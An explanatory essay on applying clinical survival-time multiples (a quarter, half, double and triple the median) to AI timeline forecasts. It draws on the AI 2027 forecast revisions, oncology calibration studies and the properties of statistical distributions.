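# Turning a median AI timeline forecast into calibrated early and late scenarios

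## What a median forecast leaves out and how multiples fill it in

An AI timeline forecast estimates when AI systems will first reach a stated capability. The capability may be narrow, such as a given score on a benchmark (a standard test for comparing models), or broad, such as matching top human experts at nearly all intellectual work. It counts as a milestone if people can date its first achievement, and the arrival time is the time from a stated starting date to that achievement. Forecasters usually summarize their view as one number, the median, which is the time by which they think the milestone has a 50% chance of arriving. Someone who says that a milestone is "four years away" generally means that it has a 50% chance of arriving within four years and a 50% chance of arriving later or never.

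A median forecast leaves out the spread. Two forecasters can share a four-year median even if one expects the milestone in year three, four or five and the other wouldn't be surprised to see it next spring or in 2050. Some cancer doctors address the same problem by multiplying a patient's estimated median survival time by about a quarter for the worst case, a half to two for the typical range, and three for the best case. Forecasters can apply the same multiples to a median AI timeline. Whether the resulting ranges are reliable is an empirical question, and answering it first requires being clear about what a median is.

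### Median, mode and mean

The median is one point on a cumulative distribution, a curve that gives the probability that the milestone has arrived by each date. The curve starts near zero and crosses 50% at the median. The 10% and 90% points mark the early and late cases, and the typical range runs from the 25% point to the 75% point, which covers the middle half of the forecast. The curve need not reach 100%, since a forecaster may think the milestone might never come.

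The mode is the most likely year, where the cumulative probability curve climbs most steeply. The mean is the average of all possible arrival times, each weighted by its probability. In a symmetrical forecast, all three are the same. AI forecasts are lopsided because the milestone can't arrive before today but can arrive decades late, so the mode usually comes first, then the median, then the mean.

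In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, an essay about planning under uncertainty, the philosopher Toby Ord discusses former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo thinks 2028 is the most likely year, but gives only a 27% chance that such AI arrives by then. His median is 2030, four years out, with a 10% chance that it arrives within one year and a 10% chance that it takes more than 25. Ord expects almost everyone who hears "4 years" to take it as something like three to five.

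Those figures also imply a mean of at least 4.5 years. The 40% of probability between one and four years contributes at least 0.4 years, the 40% between four and 25 years at least 1.6, and the last 10% at least 2.5. The mean is probably much higher, since the figures don't limit how far beyond 25 years the last 10% extends. If that 10% averaged 80 years out instead of 30, the mean would rise by five years and the median wouldn't change. Any real chance of "never" makes the mean infinite, which gives forecasters a decent reason to prefer medians.

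The medians for successive stages don't necessarily add up to the median for the whole. Eli Lifland, one of Kokotajlo's co-authors, explained this on episode 50 of the podcast AXRP (2026). His median for an "automated coder" was about 2032 and for AI that outdoes top experts about 2035, three years later, but his median for the time between the two was only about 1.25 years. For example, suppose that each of two independent stages has a 60% chance of taking one year and a 40% chance of taking ten. The median for each stage is one year, but there is only a 36% chance that both take one year, so the median for the pair is eleven years. A forecaster who wants a range for the second milestone therefore needs a median for that milestone itself and can't get it by adding the medians for the stages.

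### How 2027 became a deadline

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that Kokotajlo founded, published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI matches the best human coders in March 2027 and reaches superintelligence by that December. Superintelligence here means AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task. Scott Alexander, the blogger who rewrote the text for a general audience, explained at the launch in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that Kokotajlo's median had already slipped from 2027 to 2028. The team kept 2027 in the title because it was still his mode, the single most likely year, and because changing it would have been annoying. Other team members had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s. Alexander suggested reading the story as an 80th-percentile fast scenario, meaning there was about a one in five chance that things would move at least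 that quickly.

In January 2026 the Guardian reported that Kokotajlo had "rolled back" his timeline, in a story the Irish Examiner also ran as *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. The story compared his new forecast of autonomous coding in the early 2030s with his earlier one of 2027, and gave 2034 for superintelligence. Although the story mentioned that 2027 had been a "most likely" guess, it still made the comparison, and the trade site TechCentral.ie repeated it without that qualification.

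The AI Futures Project replied later that month with *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. The old figure in the press comparison was a mode. The new one was the updated model's output with every parameter set to its median, which can differ a lot from the median of the model's many simulated runs. The parameters were also Lifland's, although the articles presented the result as Kokotajlo's view. The change is much smaller in a like-for-like comparison. Kokotajlo's median for expert-level AI went from 2028 in April 2025 to December 2030 in January 2026. Lifland said on AXRP that Kokotajlo's most likely year was still around 2028 or 2029.

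So the newspapers were right about the direction of the change but wrong about its size. The authors bear some of the blame because, as they conceded, they had not reported their old medians or new mode very prominently. Lifland also thought the scenario's name had led people to fix on exactly 2027.

The delay didn't last the year. By April, Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that they all now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They define this as AI so capable that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. A reader who had kept the whole probability distribution would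 have seen these updates as shifts in the curve, rather than having to replace one forecast year with another twice in eleven months.

### The rule on a four-year median

Here is what the four multiples do to a median of four years, with dates for a forecast made in December 2026.

| Point on the curve | Multiple | Arrival time | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (early case) | 0.25 | 1 year | December 2027 |
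| 25% | 0.5 | 2 years | December 2028 |
| 50% (median) | 1 | 4 years | December 2030 |
| 75% | 2 | 8 years | December 2034 |
| 90% (late case) | 3 | 12 years | December 2038 |

Half of the probability lies outside the typical range of two to eight years, and a fifth lies outside even the span from one to twelve years. If we spread the probability evenly within each row of the table, only about 19% falls in the three-to-five-year window that Ord expects listeners to hear.

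The table also shows why a forecaster can sincerely name a most likely year well before the median. The second year has 15% of the probability. Years three and four share 25%, and years five to eight share 25%, a little over 6% each. The most likely single year is therefore probably the second or third, even though the chance of arrival by the end of the second is only 25%. Kokotajlo was in roughly this position.

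Multiplying and dividing a median by some factor has an advantage over adding and subtracting years, because the resulting band widens with the horizon and never reaches back before the starting date. "Give or take three years" is tolerable for a four-year median, but it is absurd for a six-month one and far too confident for a thirty-year one. Forecasters sometimes use multiples already. *AI 2027* expected AI to go from roughly a research engineer's level to beyond all humans in one year, and called it plausible for this to happen up to about five times slower or faster, which gives a band from about ten weeks to five years. It attached no probability to that band, so nobody can check whether the band was too wide or too narrow.

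The quarter-to-three band can be checked against outcomes because it comes with probabilities. Suppose a forecaster gives medians for 100 milestones and uses the rule to draw every band. If about 10 milestones arrive before their early cases, about 50 inside their typical ranges and about 10 after their late cases, the forecasts are calibrated, meaning that the stated probabilities match the observed frequencies. Coverage, the share of outcomes that land inside ranges of a given stated probability, should be near 50% for the typical ranges and near 80% for the spans from early case to late case. A single outcome is weak evidence of calibration or miscalibration. For example, a milestone with a four-year median that arrives after eleven months is earlier than its early case, but one in ten should be. Even 100 outcomes may be less evidence than they seem, because one burst of progress can bring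 many milestones forward together.

Milestones with different medians can be compared by their outcome ratio, which is the time a milestone actually takes divided by its median forecast. A milestone that takes three years when the median forecast was four has an outcome ratio of 0.75, and so does one that takes fifteen years when the median was twenty. Under the rule, a tenth of outcome ratios fall below 0.25, half fall between 0.5 and 2, and a tenth are above 3.

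A forecaster can easily achieve high coverage by giving wide ranges. A range from tomorrow to the year 2500 would contain nearly every outcome, but it would be too wide to be useful. Statisticians therefore also care about sharpness, which is how narrow the ranges are, and prefer the sharper of two forecasters when both are calibrated.

Some milestones will not have arrived when someone checks the forecasts. Suppose that in December 2022 a forecaster gave ten milestones a median of four years each, and that by December 2026 five have arrived. The other five are censored, meaning we know only that their ratio of actual time to median forecast exceeds 1. If we drop them, every remaining ratio is 1 or less, and the forecaster's medians look much too long, even though half of the milestones arrived by the median, as expected.

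The forecast and the outcome must also concern the same thing. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project admitted that its published materials had implied that its forecasts allowed for non-technical slowdowns, such as government intervention, while some of its authors were assuming there would be none. Its forecasts are now conditional on development going as fast as is technically feasible. If governments impose a delay, a late arrival will be weak evidence about whether the median was good.

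### Early and late, not worst and best

In cancer prognosis the event is death, so the shortest survival times are the worst case and the longest are the best. If the same labels are applied to an AI milestone, the "best case" is the one in which the milestone takes longest to arrive.

Ord recommends hedging against transformative AI coming soon because that is when the world would be least prepared for it. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July that the AI Futures Project wants to delay superintelligence to 2040 so that the world is ready for it. Ord also estimates that a book takes about five years from the start of planning to have real impact, and he gives transformative AI about a one-in-five chance of arriving within that time, so early arrival is the bad case for anyone with a project of that length.

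"Early" and "late" describe only the date, and people differ on which is worse. The late case would be terrible for a patient whose only hope is a drug that AI-driven research has yet to find. An investor who has borrowed to build data centres may also dread it, though with less at stake. Many people have reasons to prefer each case, because they want the cures soon and the upheaval later.

The neutral labels may also make arguments about timelines less heated. Ord notes that people who worry about AI tend to talk about the next few years, because arrival then would matter so much, while more conservative people point out that ten or twenty years is more likely than two or three. Both views can be consistent with the same probability distribution.

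### When the clock starts

Multiples apply to durations, so a forecaster who has a calendar date must first convert it into the length of time between a starting date and the forecast date. That length depends on which starting date the forecaster uses.

Suppose a benchmark came out in December 2024, and in December 2026 a forecaster gives December 2030 as the median date for the first model to score 90% on it. The forecaster could measure the wait from the date of the forecast or from the benchmark's release.

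| | Clock starts at the forecast (December 2026) | Clock starts at the release (December 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Median arrival time | 4 years | 6 years |
| Early case | December 2027 | June 2026 |
| Typical range | December 2028 to December 2034 | December 2027 to December 2036 |
| Late case | December 2038 | December 2042 |

The median date is the same in both columns, but the late cases are four years apart, and the early case in the second column falls six months before the forecaster made the forecast. The second column's band puts between 10% and 25% of its probability before December 2026, although the forecaster already knows that the milestone didn't arrive by then. Removing that share and rescaling the rest to 100% moves the median to where the old cumulative curve stood between 55% and 62.5%. That is later than December 2030, so the band is inconsistent with the median used to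 build it.

The time in a person's forecast should be counted from the day they made it. Counting from a benchmark's release date is appropriate for estimating how long benchmarks usually last before a model solves them. The median for that estimate comes from the lifetimes of past benchmarks, and anyone who applies it to a two-year-old benchmark has to account for the two years it has already gone unsolved.

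The same care applies when a forecaster returns to the same date. According to the AI Futures Project's list of Kokotajlo's past medians, his median was 2030 in November 2020 and December 2030 in January 2026, although the wording had changed and in 2020 he was forecasting a "point of no return". The date hardly moved, but it was nearly ten years away in 2020 and only about five in 2026. For the 2020 forecast, the rule would have put the early case in 2023 and the late case around 2050. For the 2026 forecast, it puts the early case in the spring of 2027 and the late case in 2040. Anyone who scores the 2020 forecast has to use the 2020 band, even if his later forecasts have narrower ones.

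## How the multiples have performed for cancer survival

The quarter-to-three rule grew out of work by cancer researchers in Sydney, who started by testing how well oncologists could forecast survival. In *Disarming the guarded prognosis*, Stockler, Tattersall and colleagues (2005) studied patients with incurable cancer who were new to a Sydney hospital's oncology clinics. For each patient, the oncologist estimated how long 90%, 50% and 10% of similar patients would survive. The first estimate is the early case, because 10% of patients would have died by then, the second is the median, and the third is the late case.

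The oncologists gave estimates for 102 patients, generally within a week or two of the first consultation. After a median follow-up of 35 months, 86 had died. Median survival was 12 months.

### Calibrated but imprecise

Half of the patients lived at least as long as their oncologist's median estimate. Ten percent died before their early case, as forecast, but 17% outlived their late case, when only 10% should have. The range between the two cases therefore covered 73% of outcomes instead of 80%. With about a hundred patients, chance can easily move a 10% figure by three points, but a seven-point difference is harder to attribute to chance.

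The forecasts did much worse at predicting when a particular patient would die. Only 5% of patients died within a month of the predicted time, and 32% within three months. Only 29% of the predictions were precise by a common standard in this field, which requires a prediction to be between 0.67 and 1.33 times the actual survival time. The misses were too long about as often as they were too short.

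Calibration alone takes little skill here, because a doctor who told every patient "12 months" would also have seen about half of them live longer. But these oncologists had some ability to predict which patients would live longer. The rank correlation between predicted and actual survival was 0.60, and when Stockler and colleagues grouped patients by predicted survival, each group's actual median was close to the prediction. The forecasts still left more than half of the variation in survival unexplained.

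The researchers then used what this report calls the outcome ratio to examine how survival times spread around the oncologists' medians. They compared the spread with an exponential distribution, in which the number of survivors halves over each successive period of equal length.

| Actual survival as a multiple of the predicted median | Share of patients | Share under an exponential distribution |
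|---|---|---|
| A sixth or less | 4% | about 10% |
| Half to double | 61% | 46% |
| At least three to four times | 6% | about 10% |

From this they proposed the original version of the rule, which put the typical range at half to double the median, the worst case at about a sixth of the median, and the best case at three to four times the median. They admitted that the exponential distribution fit well by luck, since they had tried no other.

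The patients' survival times were bunched more tightly than in an exponential distribution. Only about 10% fell outside the outer multiples, when the rule allows for 20%. So for the same patients, the multiples were too wide and the oncologists' own ranges were slightly too narrow. Both results look a bit better than they should, partly because sixteen patients were still alive and some of them would outlive their late cases. The oncologists had also recorded estimates for only half of the eligible patients, and Stockler and colleagues suspected that these were the more predictable ones.

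### From a sixth to a quarter

The newer multiples of a quarter, a half, two and three are based largely on survival curves published in clinical trials. In *How long have I got?*, Kiely, Soon and colleagues (2011) collected 36 trials of first-line chemotherapy for breast cancer that had spread, covering 13,083 women. From each curve they read off the median and the times by which 10%, 25%, 75% and 90% of the women had died. They multiplied each median by the four multiples and compared the results with the other four times.

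They counted an estimate as accurate if it was between 0.75 and 1.33 times the true value. For example, if 10% of the women in a trial had died by six months, any estimate from four and a half to eight months would count as accurate. If deaths came at a steady rate, about 8% would have died by four and a half months and 13% by eight, so an "accurate" estimate of the 10% point could still be off by two or three percentage points.

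The table shows the share of curves on which each multiple passed. The last column covers 10,566 patients in 25 later trials of endocrine therapy, which blocks the hormones that some breast cancers need to grow.

| Multiple of the median | Time it estimates | Accurate for chemotherapy | Accurate for endocrine therapy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 10% have died | 73% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 25% have died | 97% | 93% |
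| 2 | 75% have died | 95% | 76% |
| 3 | 90% have died | 96% | too few curves to judge |

For chemotherapy, the quarter multiple was clearly the weakest of the four. Averaged across trials, median survival was 21.7 months, and 10% of the women had died by 6.3 months. That is 0.29 of the median rather than a quarter, which may explain the weaker result. The other three points were about 0.55, 1.7 and 2.6 times the median. The rule's band was a little too wide at both ends, though usually by less than the test allowed.

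A sixth of the median would have done much worse, since it puts the early case at 3.6 months. Trial patients are generally fitter than patients in ordinary clinics, so fewer of them die in the first weeks. Plana, Fell and colleagues (2022), in *Cancer patient survival can be parametrized to improve trial precision*, reconstructed survival data from 237 treatment groups in trials for breast, bowel, lung and prostate cancer. In the typical group, the risk of death also rose over time, whereas an exponential distribution has a constant risk. A rising risk means fewer early deaths for a given median, which raises the early multiple from a sixth towards a quarter.

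### Immunotherapy and mixed populations

The rule's early multiples did badly for immunotherapy, which gets the patient's immune system to attack the tumour. Smith-Uffen, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating scenarios for survival time in patients with advanced melanoma receiving immunotherapy*, applied the rule to trials of newer treatments for advanced skin cancer. Ten immunotherapy groups had been followed for long enough to have a median. The quarter multiple was accurate in none of them and the half multiple in three, even though the test was slightly more lenient than the one for breast cancer. In every error, more patients died early than the rule implied. Smaller multiples did better, with a sixth of the median accurate for the 10% point in 60% of the groups and a third accurate for the 25% point in 90%.

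The misses were large. In groups that took a single immunotherapy drug as their first treatment, median survival averaged 36.5 months, so the rule would put the early case at about nine months, a quarter of the median. But 10% of patients had died by 4.4 months. Among groups that took combinations of immunotherapy drugs, only one had reached its median, at 73 months. The rule would put the early case there at about 18 months, but in a typical combination group more than 25% of patients had died by then.

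By contrast, the quarter multiple worked in four of the five groups that took targeted drugs (which block particular molecules the tumour needs), so the disease itself doesn't explain why the multiple failed in other groups.

Lung cancer gives an even clearer comparison. *Scenarios for Survival from Randomized Trials of Immune Checkpoint Inhibitors*, a 2026 preprint, covers 18 trials with 14,515 participants, who had immunotherapy either alone or with chemotherapy. The typical median was almost the same for both treatments, at 17 and 18 months. The quarter multiple was accurate in seven of the 13 groups on the combination but only one of the nine on immunotherapy alone. The half multiple was accurate in all 13 combination groups but only three of the nine others. Someone who knew only the median could not have told which kind of survival curve a group would have.

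A common explanation is that immunotherapy splits patients into two groups. Some get little benefit and die about as quickly as before, while others respond and live for years. Suppose that out of 100 patients, 60 are in a group that halves every eight months and the other 40 survive indefinitely. The first group alone would have a median of eight months and a 10% point of about 1.2 months. Adding the 40 survivors raises the median to nearly 21 months, because 50 of the 60 must now die before half of all patients have. The 10% point rises only to about 2.1 months, which is a tenth of the new median, and the 25% point is three-tenths of the median. A quarter of the median is about five months, and by then 22 patients have died instead of ten.

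The rule fails completely at the late end. It puts the 75th death at about 41 months, twice the median, but in this example only 60 patients ever die.

Real survival curves often have this shape. *The Predicted Impact of Ipilimumab Usage on Survival* describes a melanoma trial in which survival fell steeply, then levelled off from about a year and a half until the trial ended at 4.6 years. By then, about 17% of patients on the immunotherapy drug ipilimumab were still alive, compared with 4% in the comparison group. *Long-Term Survival in Patients With Advanced Melanoma* also reports flattening curves, among 2,490 people treated in ordinary practice rather than in a trial. Some health economists model long-term survivors separately. *Development and validation of a decision model*, which simulates lung cancer treatment in the Netherlands, treats 23% of immunotherapy patients as long-term survivors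 who no longer risk dying of the cancer.

Plana and colleagues doubt that two populations are necessary. They found that a single smooth distribution fitted overall survival on immunotherapy about as well as a mixture of two. They traced much of the early drop in a different measure, the time until the cancer gets worse, to the timing of patients' first scans. Their data are weakest for very long survival, where a permanent plateau would appear, so they can't determine whether there are two populations. But survival times in their immunotherapy trials were more spread out relative to the median than in the comparison groups. The rule's early multiples would be too high for such a curve whether or not there are two kinds of patient.

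A forecaster's beliefs about AI can also be a mixture. Someone may think that current methods will either reach a milestone within a few years or stall until a new idea arrives, perhaps decades later. The median of that forecast can fall in the gap between the two possibilities, and a quarter of that median is a poor guide to how soon the first one could happen.

### Two tests of accuracy

The trial reviews and the original Sydney study tested different things. The reviews took the median of a known survival curve and checked whether the multiples reproduced the rest of the curve. The median was correct by construction, so only the shape of the curve could make the rule fail. In the Sydney study, an oncologist forecast a median before anyone knew the outcome, and the study measured how often patients' actual survival fell inside a band around it. That band can fail because either the multiples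 or the forecast median is wrong.

The multiples can pass the first test and still fail the second, because checking them against published curves can't reveal errors in a doctor's medians. Suppose survival follows the quarter-to-three rule perfectly but a doctor's medians are all twice as long as they should be. A quarter of the stated median is then half the true median, so 25% of patients die before their early case instead of 10%.

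The median in an AI forecast is a guess, like an oncologist's estimate, because nobody has a curve of arrival times for AI that matches top human experts. The band therefore has to allow for errors in the median itself, and the 97% accuracy of the half multiple in breast cancer trials is no reason to expect similar reliability for AI timelines. The studies of oncologists' own medians are more informative, and two later ones used the newer multiples.

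In *The median informs the message* (Kiely, Martin and colleagues), 21 oncologists estimated survival for 114 patients with advanced cancer. In *Using three scenarios to explain life expectancy in advanced cancer* (Nahm, Stockler and colleagues, 2022), 33 oncologists used a web tool that turned their median estimates into ranges, which they then discussed with 222 patients. Nahm and colleagues specified in advance what share of patients they expected in each range, and they used a statistical method that accounts for patients who were still alive instead of dropping them.

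| Share of patients who lived | Under the newer rule | Stockler and colleagues | Kiely and colleagues | Nahm and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer than the oncologist's median | 50% | 50% | 61% | 54% |
| A quarter of the median or less | 10% | 4% (a sixth or less) | 6% | 7% |
| Half to double the median | 50% | 61% | 63% | 51% |
| Three times the median or more | 10% | 6% (three to four times) | 14% | 13% |

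These are good results. In the newest study, almost exactly 50% of patients had survival times within the typical range, with a margin of error of about eight points either way, and 80% fell between the early and late cases. In the two later studies, slightly too few patients died very early and slightly too many lived very long, as one would expect if the oncologists' medians were a little short. The forecasts were no more precise than before, since only 27% of the medians in the newest study came within a third of the actual survival time.

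The rule worked because the oncologists' medians were nearly unbiased, but not all doctors' medians are. Stockler and colleagues cite an earlier study of 468 hospice patients, who lived for a median of 24 days. Doctors' predictions were more than a third too long for 63% of them, so at least 63% died before three-quarters of their predicted time had passed. If the medians had been right and the rule had held, between 25% and 50% would have died by then. *Performance of clinician prediction of survival in oncology outpatients with advanced cancer* found the opposite bias in eight oncologists' predictions for 200 patients, which were too short in 43.5% of cases and too long in 23%.

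No set of multiples can correct for a bias that the forecaster doesn't know about. Doctors can find their own bias by comparing past predictions with when their patients died, and then adjust the median before multiplying it.

### Advantages that AI forecasters lack

Oncologists can learn from many similar cases. Thousands of women have had the same chemotherapy for the same stage of breast cancer, and knowing when one woman died is little help in predicting when another will. Each AI milestone has only one arrival date, and the arrival dates of different milestones may not be independent. It is also less clear which past achievements to compare with AI that can do the work of a top scientist.

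Oncologists usually learn how their forecasts turned out within a few years. When Stockler and colleagues did their analysis, 84% of the patients had died, so they could check the late end of the range as well as the early end. Many AI forecasts concern milestones that may still be years away. The immunotherapy trials show how such a wait limits the evidence. Of the 21 treatment groups in the melanoma review, six hadn't yet reached their median, and none had been followed until only 10% of patients were alive. Smith-Uffen and colleagues could show that the quarter multiple was wrong, but they had almost no evidence on whether tripling the median was right.

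An oncologist can start with a median from a trial and adjust it for the individual patient. The oncologists who used the web tool could draw on published studies and prognostic calculators as well as their own experience. AI forecasters can look up how long earlier benchmarks lasted, but for broader capabilities they have to produce the median from models and judgment. Even when the median is well founded, the spread of outcomes around it can change. Chemotherapy trials had supported the quarter multiple for years before immunotherapy changed the survival curve, and a new method of building AI could similarly make multiples calibrated on past milestones unreliable.

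## Which distributions produce which multiples

The quarter multiple failed for immunotherapy because the survival curve had a different shape. Multiples depend on a curve's shape but not its length. If a forecaster doubles every time in a forecast, the median, early case and late case all double, so the ratios between them stay the same. Forecasters who disagree widely about dates can therefore use the same multiples, as long as they agree about shape. In Forethought's essay, Toby Ord describes forecasts that Kokotajlo and two other researchers made in 2023 as having the same kind of shape, "just stretched differently".

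A few standard distributions cover most of the shapes a forecaster might have in mind. Each produces different multiples and fits a different account of how progress happens.

### From a formula to four multiples

Let x be the waiting time measured in medians, so x is 2 at twice the median. Let p be the probability that the milestone has arrived by time x. The multiples are the values of x that solve the formula linking x to p when p is 10%, 25%, 75% and 90%.

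The exponential distribution's multiples are the easiest to calculate. The chance that the milestone still hasn't arrived halves each time a period equal to the median passes, so after x medians it is 2^(−x). Setting this equal to 1 − p, where p is the chance that the milestone has arrived, gives x = log₂(1/(1 − p)). The 10% point is 0.15 times the median, the 75% point is 2 times, and the 90% point is 3.3 times.

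The Weibull distribution adds a shape parameter k to the exponential. The chance of still waiting becomes 2^(−x^k), so we raise each exponential multiple to the power 1/k. Setting k to 1 gives the exponential again, while a k above 1 moves every multiple closer to 1 and narrows the band.

In a log-normal distribution, the logarithm of the arrival time follows a bell curve. The multiple of the median at cumulative probability p is e^(σz), where σ sets the width of the curve and z is the number of standard deviations from its centre to the point for p. The 75% point has a z of 0.674, so it falls at double the median when σ is ln 2 / 0.674, or about 1.03. The 90% point has a z of 1.28, so it falls at e^(1.03 × 1.28), or 3.7 times the median.

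Under the log-logistic distribution, the odds that the milestone has arrived by x times the median wait are x^β. A 75% chance means odds of 3 to 1, so a 75% chance at x = 2 requires β = log₂ 3, or about 1.58. The odds then triple every time the wait doubles, so a forecaster can work out the multiples without a calculator. The odds are 9 to 1 (90%) at exactly four times the median and 1 to 9 (10%) at a quarter of it.

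Gott's rule, proposed by the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott, predicts how long something will last from how long it has lasted so far. *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (Caves, 2000) gives the probability that the remaining time is at least Y times the present age as 1/(1 + Y). The median remaining time is therefore the present age. The odds that the end comes within Y times the present age are Y to 1, so the remaining time follows a log-logistic distribution with β equal to 1.

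| Distribution | Multiple at probability p | 10% | 25% | 75% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical rule | | 0.25 | 0.5 | 2 | 3 |
| Exponential | log₂(1/(1 − p)) | 0.15 | 0.42 | 2 | 3.3 |
| Weibull, k = 1.5 | [log₂(1/(1 − p))]^(1/k) | 0.28 | 0.56 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| Gamma, two equal stages | no simple formula | 0.32 | 0.57 | 1.6 | 2.3 |
| Log-normal, σ = 1.03 | e^(σz) | 0.27 | 0.5 | 2 | 3.7 |
| Log-logistic, β = 1.58 | (p/(1 − p))^(1/β) | 0.25 | 0.5 | 2 | 4 |
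| Gott's rule | p/(1 − p) | 0.11 | 0.33 | 3 | 9 |

### Which shape the clinical rule resembles

The exponential distribution inspired the clinical rule, but it is no longer the best match for it. The rule assigns 10% of the probability to outcomes below a quarter of the median and 10% to outcomes above three times the median. The exponential assigns 16% and 12.5%, so the range between those two points holds about 71% of outcomes instead of 80%. With a four-year median, the exponential puts the early case (the 10th percentile) at seven months, while the rule puts it at one year.

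The log-normal puts 9% of its probability below a quarter of the median and 14% above three times the median. The log-logistic puts 10% and 15% there. The rule's multiples of a quarter, a half and two therefore fit both distributions almost perfectly, but its multiple of three is too low for either and is closer to the exponential's 3.3. For a four-year median, the clinical rule puts the late case at 12 years, while a forecaster who believes in a log-normal with quartiles at half and double the median should put it at 15, and one who believes in the log-logistic should put it at 16.

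The newer multiples resemble a log-normal partly because they were rounded to memorable numbers, which widened the band. In the breast cancer trials behind them, the points averaged about 0.29, 0.55, 1.7 and 2.6 times the median. A Weibull with k at 1.4 gives 0.26, 0.53, 1.6 and 2.4, which is closer to those figures than the log-normal in the table. Stockler and colleagues had expected roughly this shape, noting that groups of similar patients should have S-shaped survival curves, with few early deaths and a steep middle, and that mixed groups should look more exponential.

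The clinical record is therefore a weak reason to choose a log-normal for AI. An argument about how AI milestones come about would be a better reason.

### What each shape assumes about progress

The hazard is the chance that the milestone arrives in the next short interval, given that it hasn't arrived yet. It determines the whole distribution of arrival times, because the probability that the milestone hasn't arrived by a given time is e raised to minus the hazard accumulated by then. Engineers study the hazard of failure in machine parts, and *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook from the US standards agency NIST, pairs common distributions with the kinds of failure that produce them. For an AI milestone, arrival takes the place of failure.

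Only the exponential distribution has a constant hazard. NIST's examples of constant-hazard processes are the arrival of cosmic-ray particles and the ticks of a Geiger counter. With a four-year median, the chance of arrival in the coming year is 16%, and it is still 16% after ten years without arrival. That might suit a milestone that depends on one lucky idea, with about the same number of people looking for it each year, but it is hard to believe for a benchmark on which scores go up every few months.

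In a Weibull distribution with k above 1, the hazard rises over time. At k = 1.5 it grows with the square root of the time elapsed. NIST derives the Weibull from a "weakest link" argument, in which a part breaks as soon as the first of many competing processes reaches a critical level. Similarly, when many laboratories are working towards the same milestone, it arrives as soon as the first one succeeds. Growing budgets would also make the hazard rise.

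The gamma distribution describes the total time to complete stages that must happen in order, each with the same constant hazard. NIST's example is a machine with backups that switch on one after another. An AI milestone that needs two breakthroughs, the second building on the first, would be similar. If each stage has a median of two years, the median for both together is 4.8 years.

A log-normal arises when many independent factors multiply, because their logarithms add and a sum of many small independent quantities tends towards a bell curve. NIST applies this to corrosion and crack growth, where each bit of damage is proportional to the damage already there. A forecaster who multiplies the research a milestone needs by several correction factors (for wasted effort, hardware delays and so on) will get a roughly log-normal distribution, as long as no single factor dominates.

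The log-logistic has a less familiar justification. Suppose arrival follows a Weibull process, but the forecaster doesn't know the overall level of the hazard. If that level follows an exponential distribution, averaging over it gives exactly a log-logistic, with β equal to the Weibull's k. Not knowing the level mainly increases the late multiple. With k = 1.58, the Weibull's early and late multiples are 0.3 and 2.1, and the corresponding log-logistic's are 0.25 and 4.

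*Not All Memories Age the Same* (2026) measured how long facts in knowledge graphs (databases that store facts as links between things) last before newer facts replace them. A log-normal distribution fitted better than a Weibull in every experiment. The paper explains that a pool of items with different Weibull curves looks roughly log-normal. AI milestones are at least as varied as database entries, but only the record of past benchmarks can show whether the milestones' lifetimes follow the same pattern.

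### A trend that crosses a threshold

Many AI forecasts assume that some measure of capability grows at a roughly steady exponential rate and that the milestone arrives when that measure reaches a threshold. The arrival time is then the remaining gap divided by the growth rate.

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), a supplement to *AI 2027*, used a model like this to estimate when a company would have a "superhuman coder". This is an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, but much faster and cheaper. The team has since replaced the model, but its main parts are simple enough to work through by hand.

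It measures capability by time horizon, a metric from the AI evaluation group METR. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long they take a skilled human. In March 2025 the starting horizon was 15 minutes at 80% reliability. Jurkovic's median guess was that a superhuman coder would need a horizon of 1.5 months of work, or about 250 hours. That is 1,000 times the starting horizon, or about ten doublings. At the median doubling time of 4.5 months, ten doublings take 45 months.

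Lifland and Jurkovic gave the doubling time an 80% range of 2.5 to 9 months. At those speeds, the ten doublings take 25 and 90 months, or 0.56 and 2 times the median. If the threshold were 20 doublings away, the median would be 90 months and the ends of the range would be 50 and 180, but the multiples would still be 0.56 and 2. An uncertain rate produces a multiplicative band because halving the speed of progress doubles the wait, however long the wait was expected to be. Because the doubling time in this model is log-normal, the arrival time is too.

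The threshold is also uncertain. Jurkovic's 80% range for the required horizon ran from 16 to 4,000 hours. That is a 250-fold range, but it corresponds to only six to 14 doublings, or ten plus or minus 40%. If the two uncertainties are independent, they combine to give a band from roughly 0.45 to 2.1 times the median.

That range is still much narrower than 0.25 to 3 times the median. For the clinical band to be right here, there must be a 10% chance that progress averages at least four times its median pace and a 10% chance that it averages less than a third of that pace. The range could be this wide if the trend speeds up or slows down. Jurkovic gave a 40% chance that each doubling would take 10% less time than the one before, and a 10% chance that each would take 10% more. Ten doublings would then take about 29 months in the first case and 72 in the second. In the first case, even an unlimited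 number of doublings would fit into 45 months, so the position of the threshold would hardly matter.

Jurkovic's final forecast, which also allowed for factors outside the models, had a median of 2028 and an 80% range from 2026 to 2040. Its late case, 2040, was therefore between four and six times as far away as its median.

The arithmetic also assumes that every doubling is equally hard, but Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people two minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30. Going from a three-minute horizon to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold jumps. A growth rate measured over the easier range would underestimate the time needed to close the rest of the gap.

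### Noise around a known trend

Even if a forecaster knew the growth rate exactly, progress would still be faster in some years than in others. Fast and slow years partly cancel out, so the accumulated error grows only with the square root of the horizon, while expected progress grows in proportion to the horizon. If the wait is four times as long, the band is about half as wide relative to the median. The Birnbaum–Saunders distribution has this property, and NIST describes its use for cracks that grow by random amounts in each stress cycle until a part breaks.

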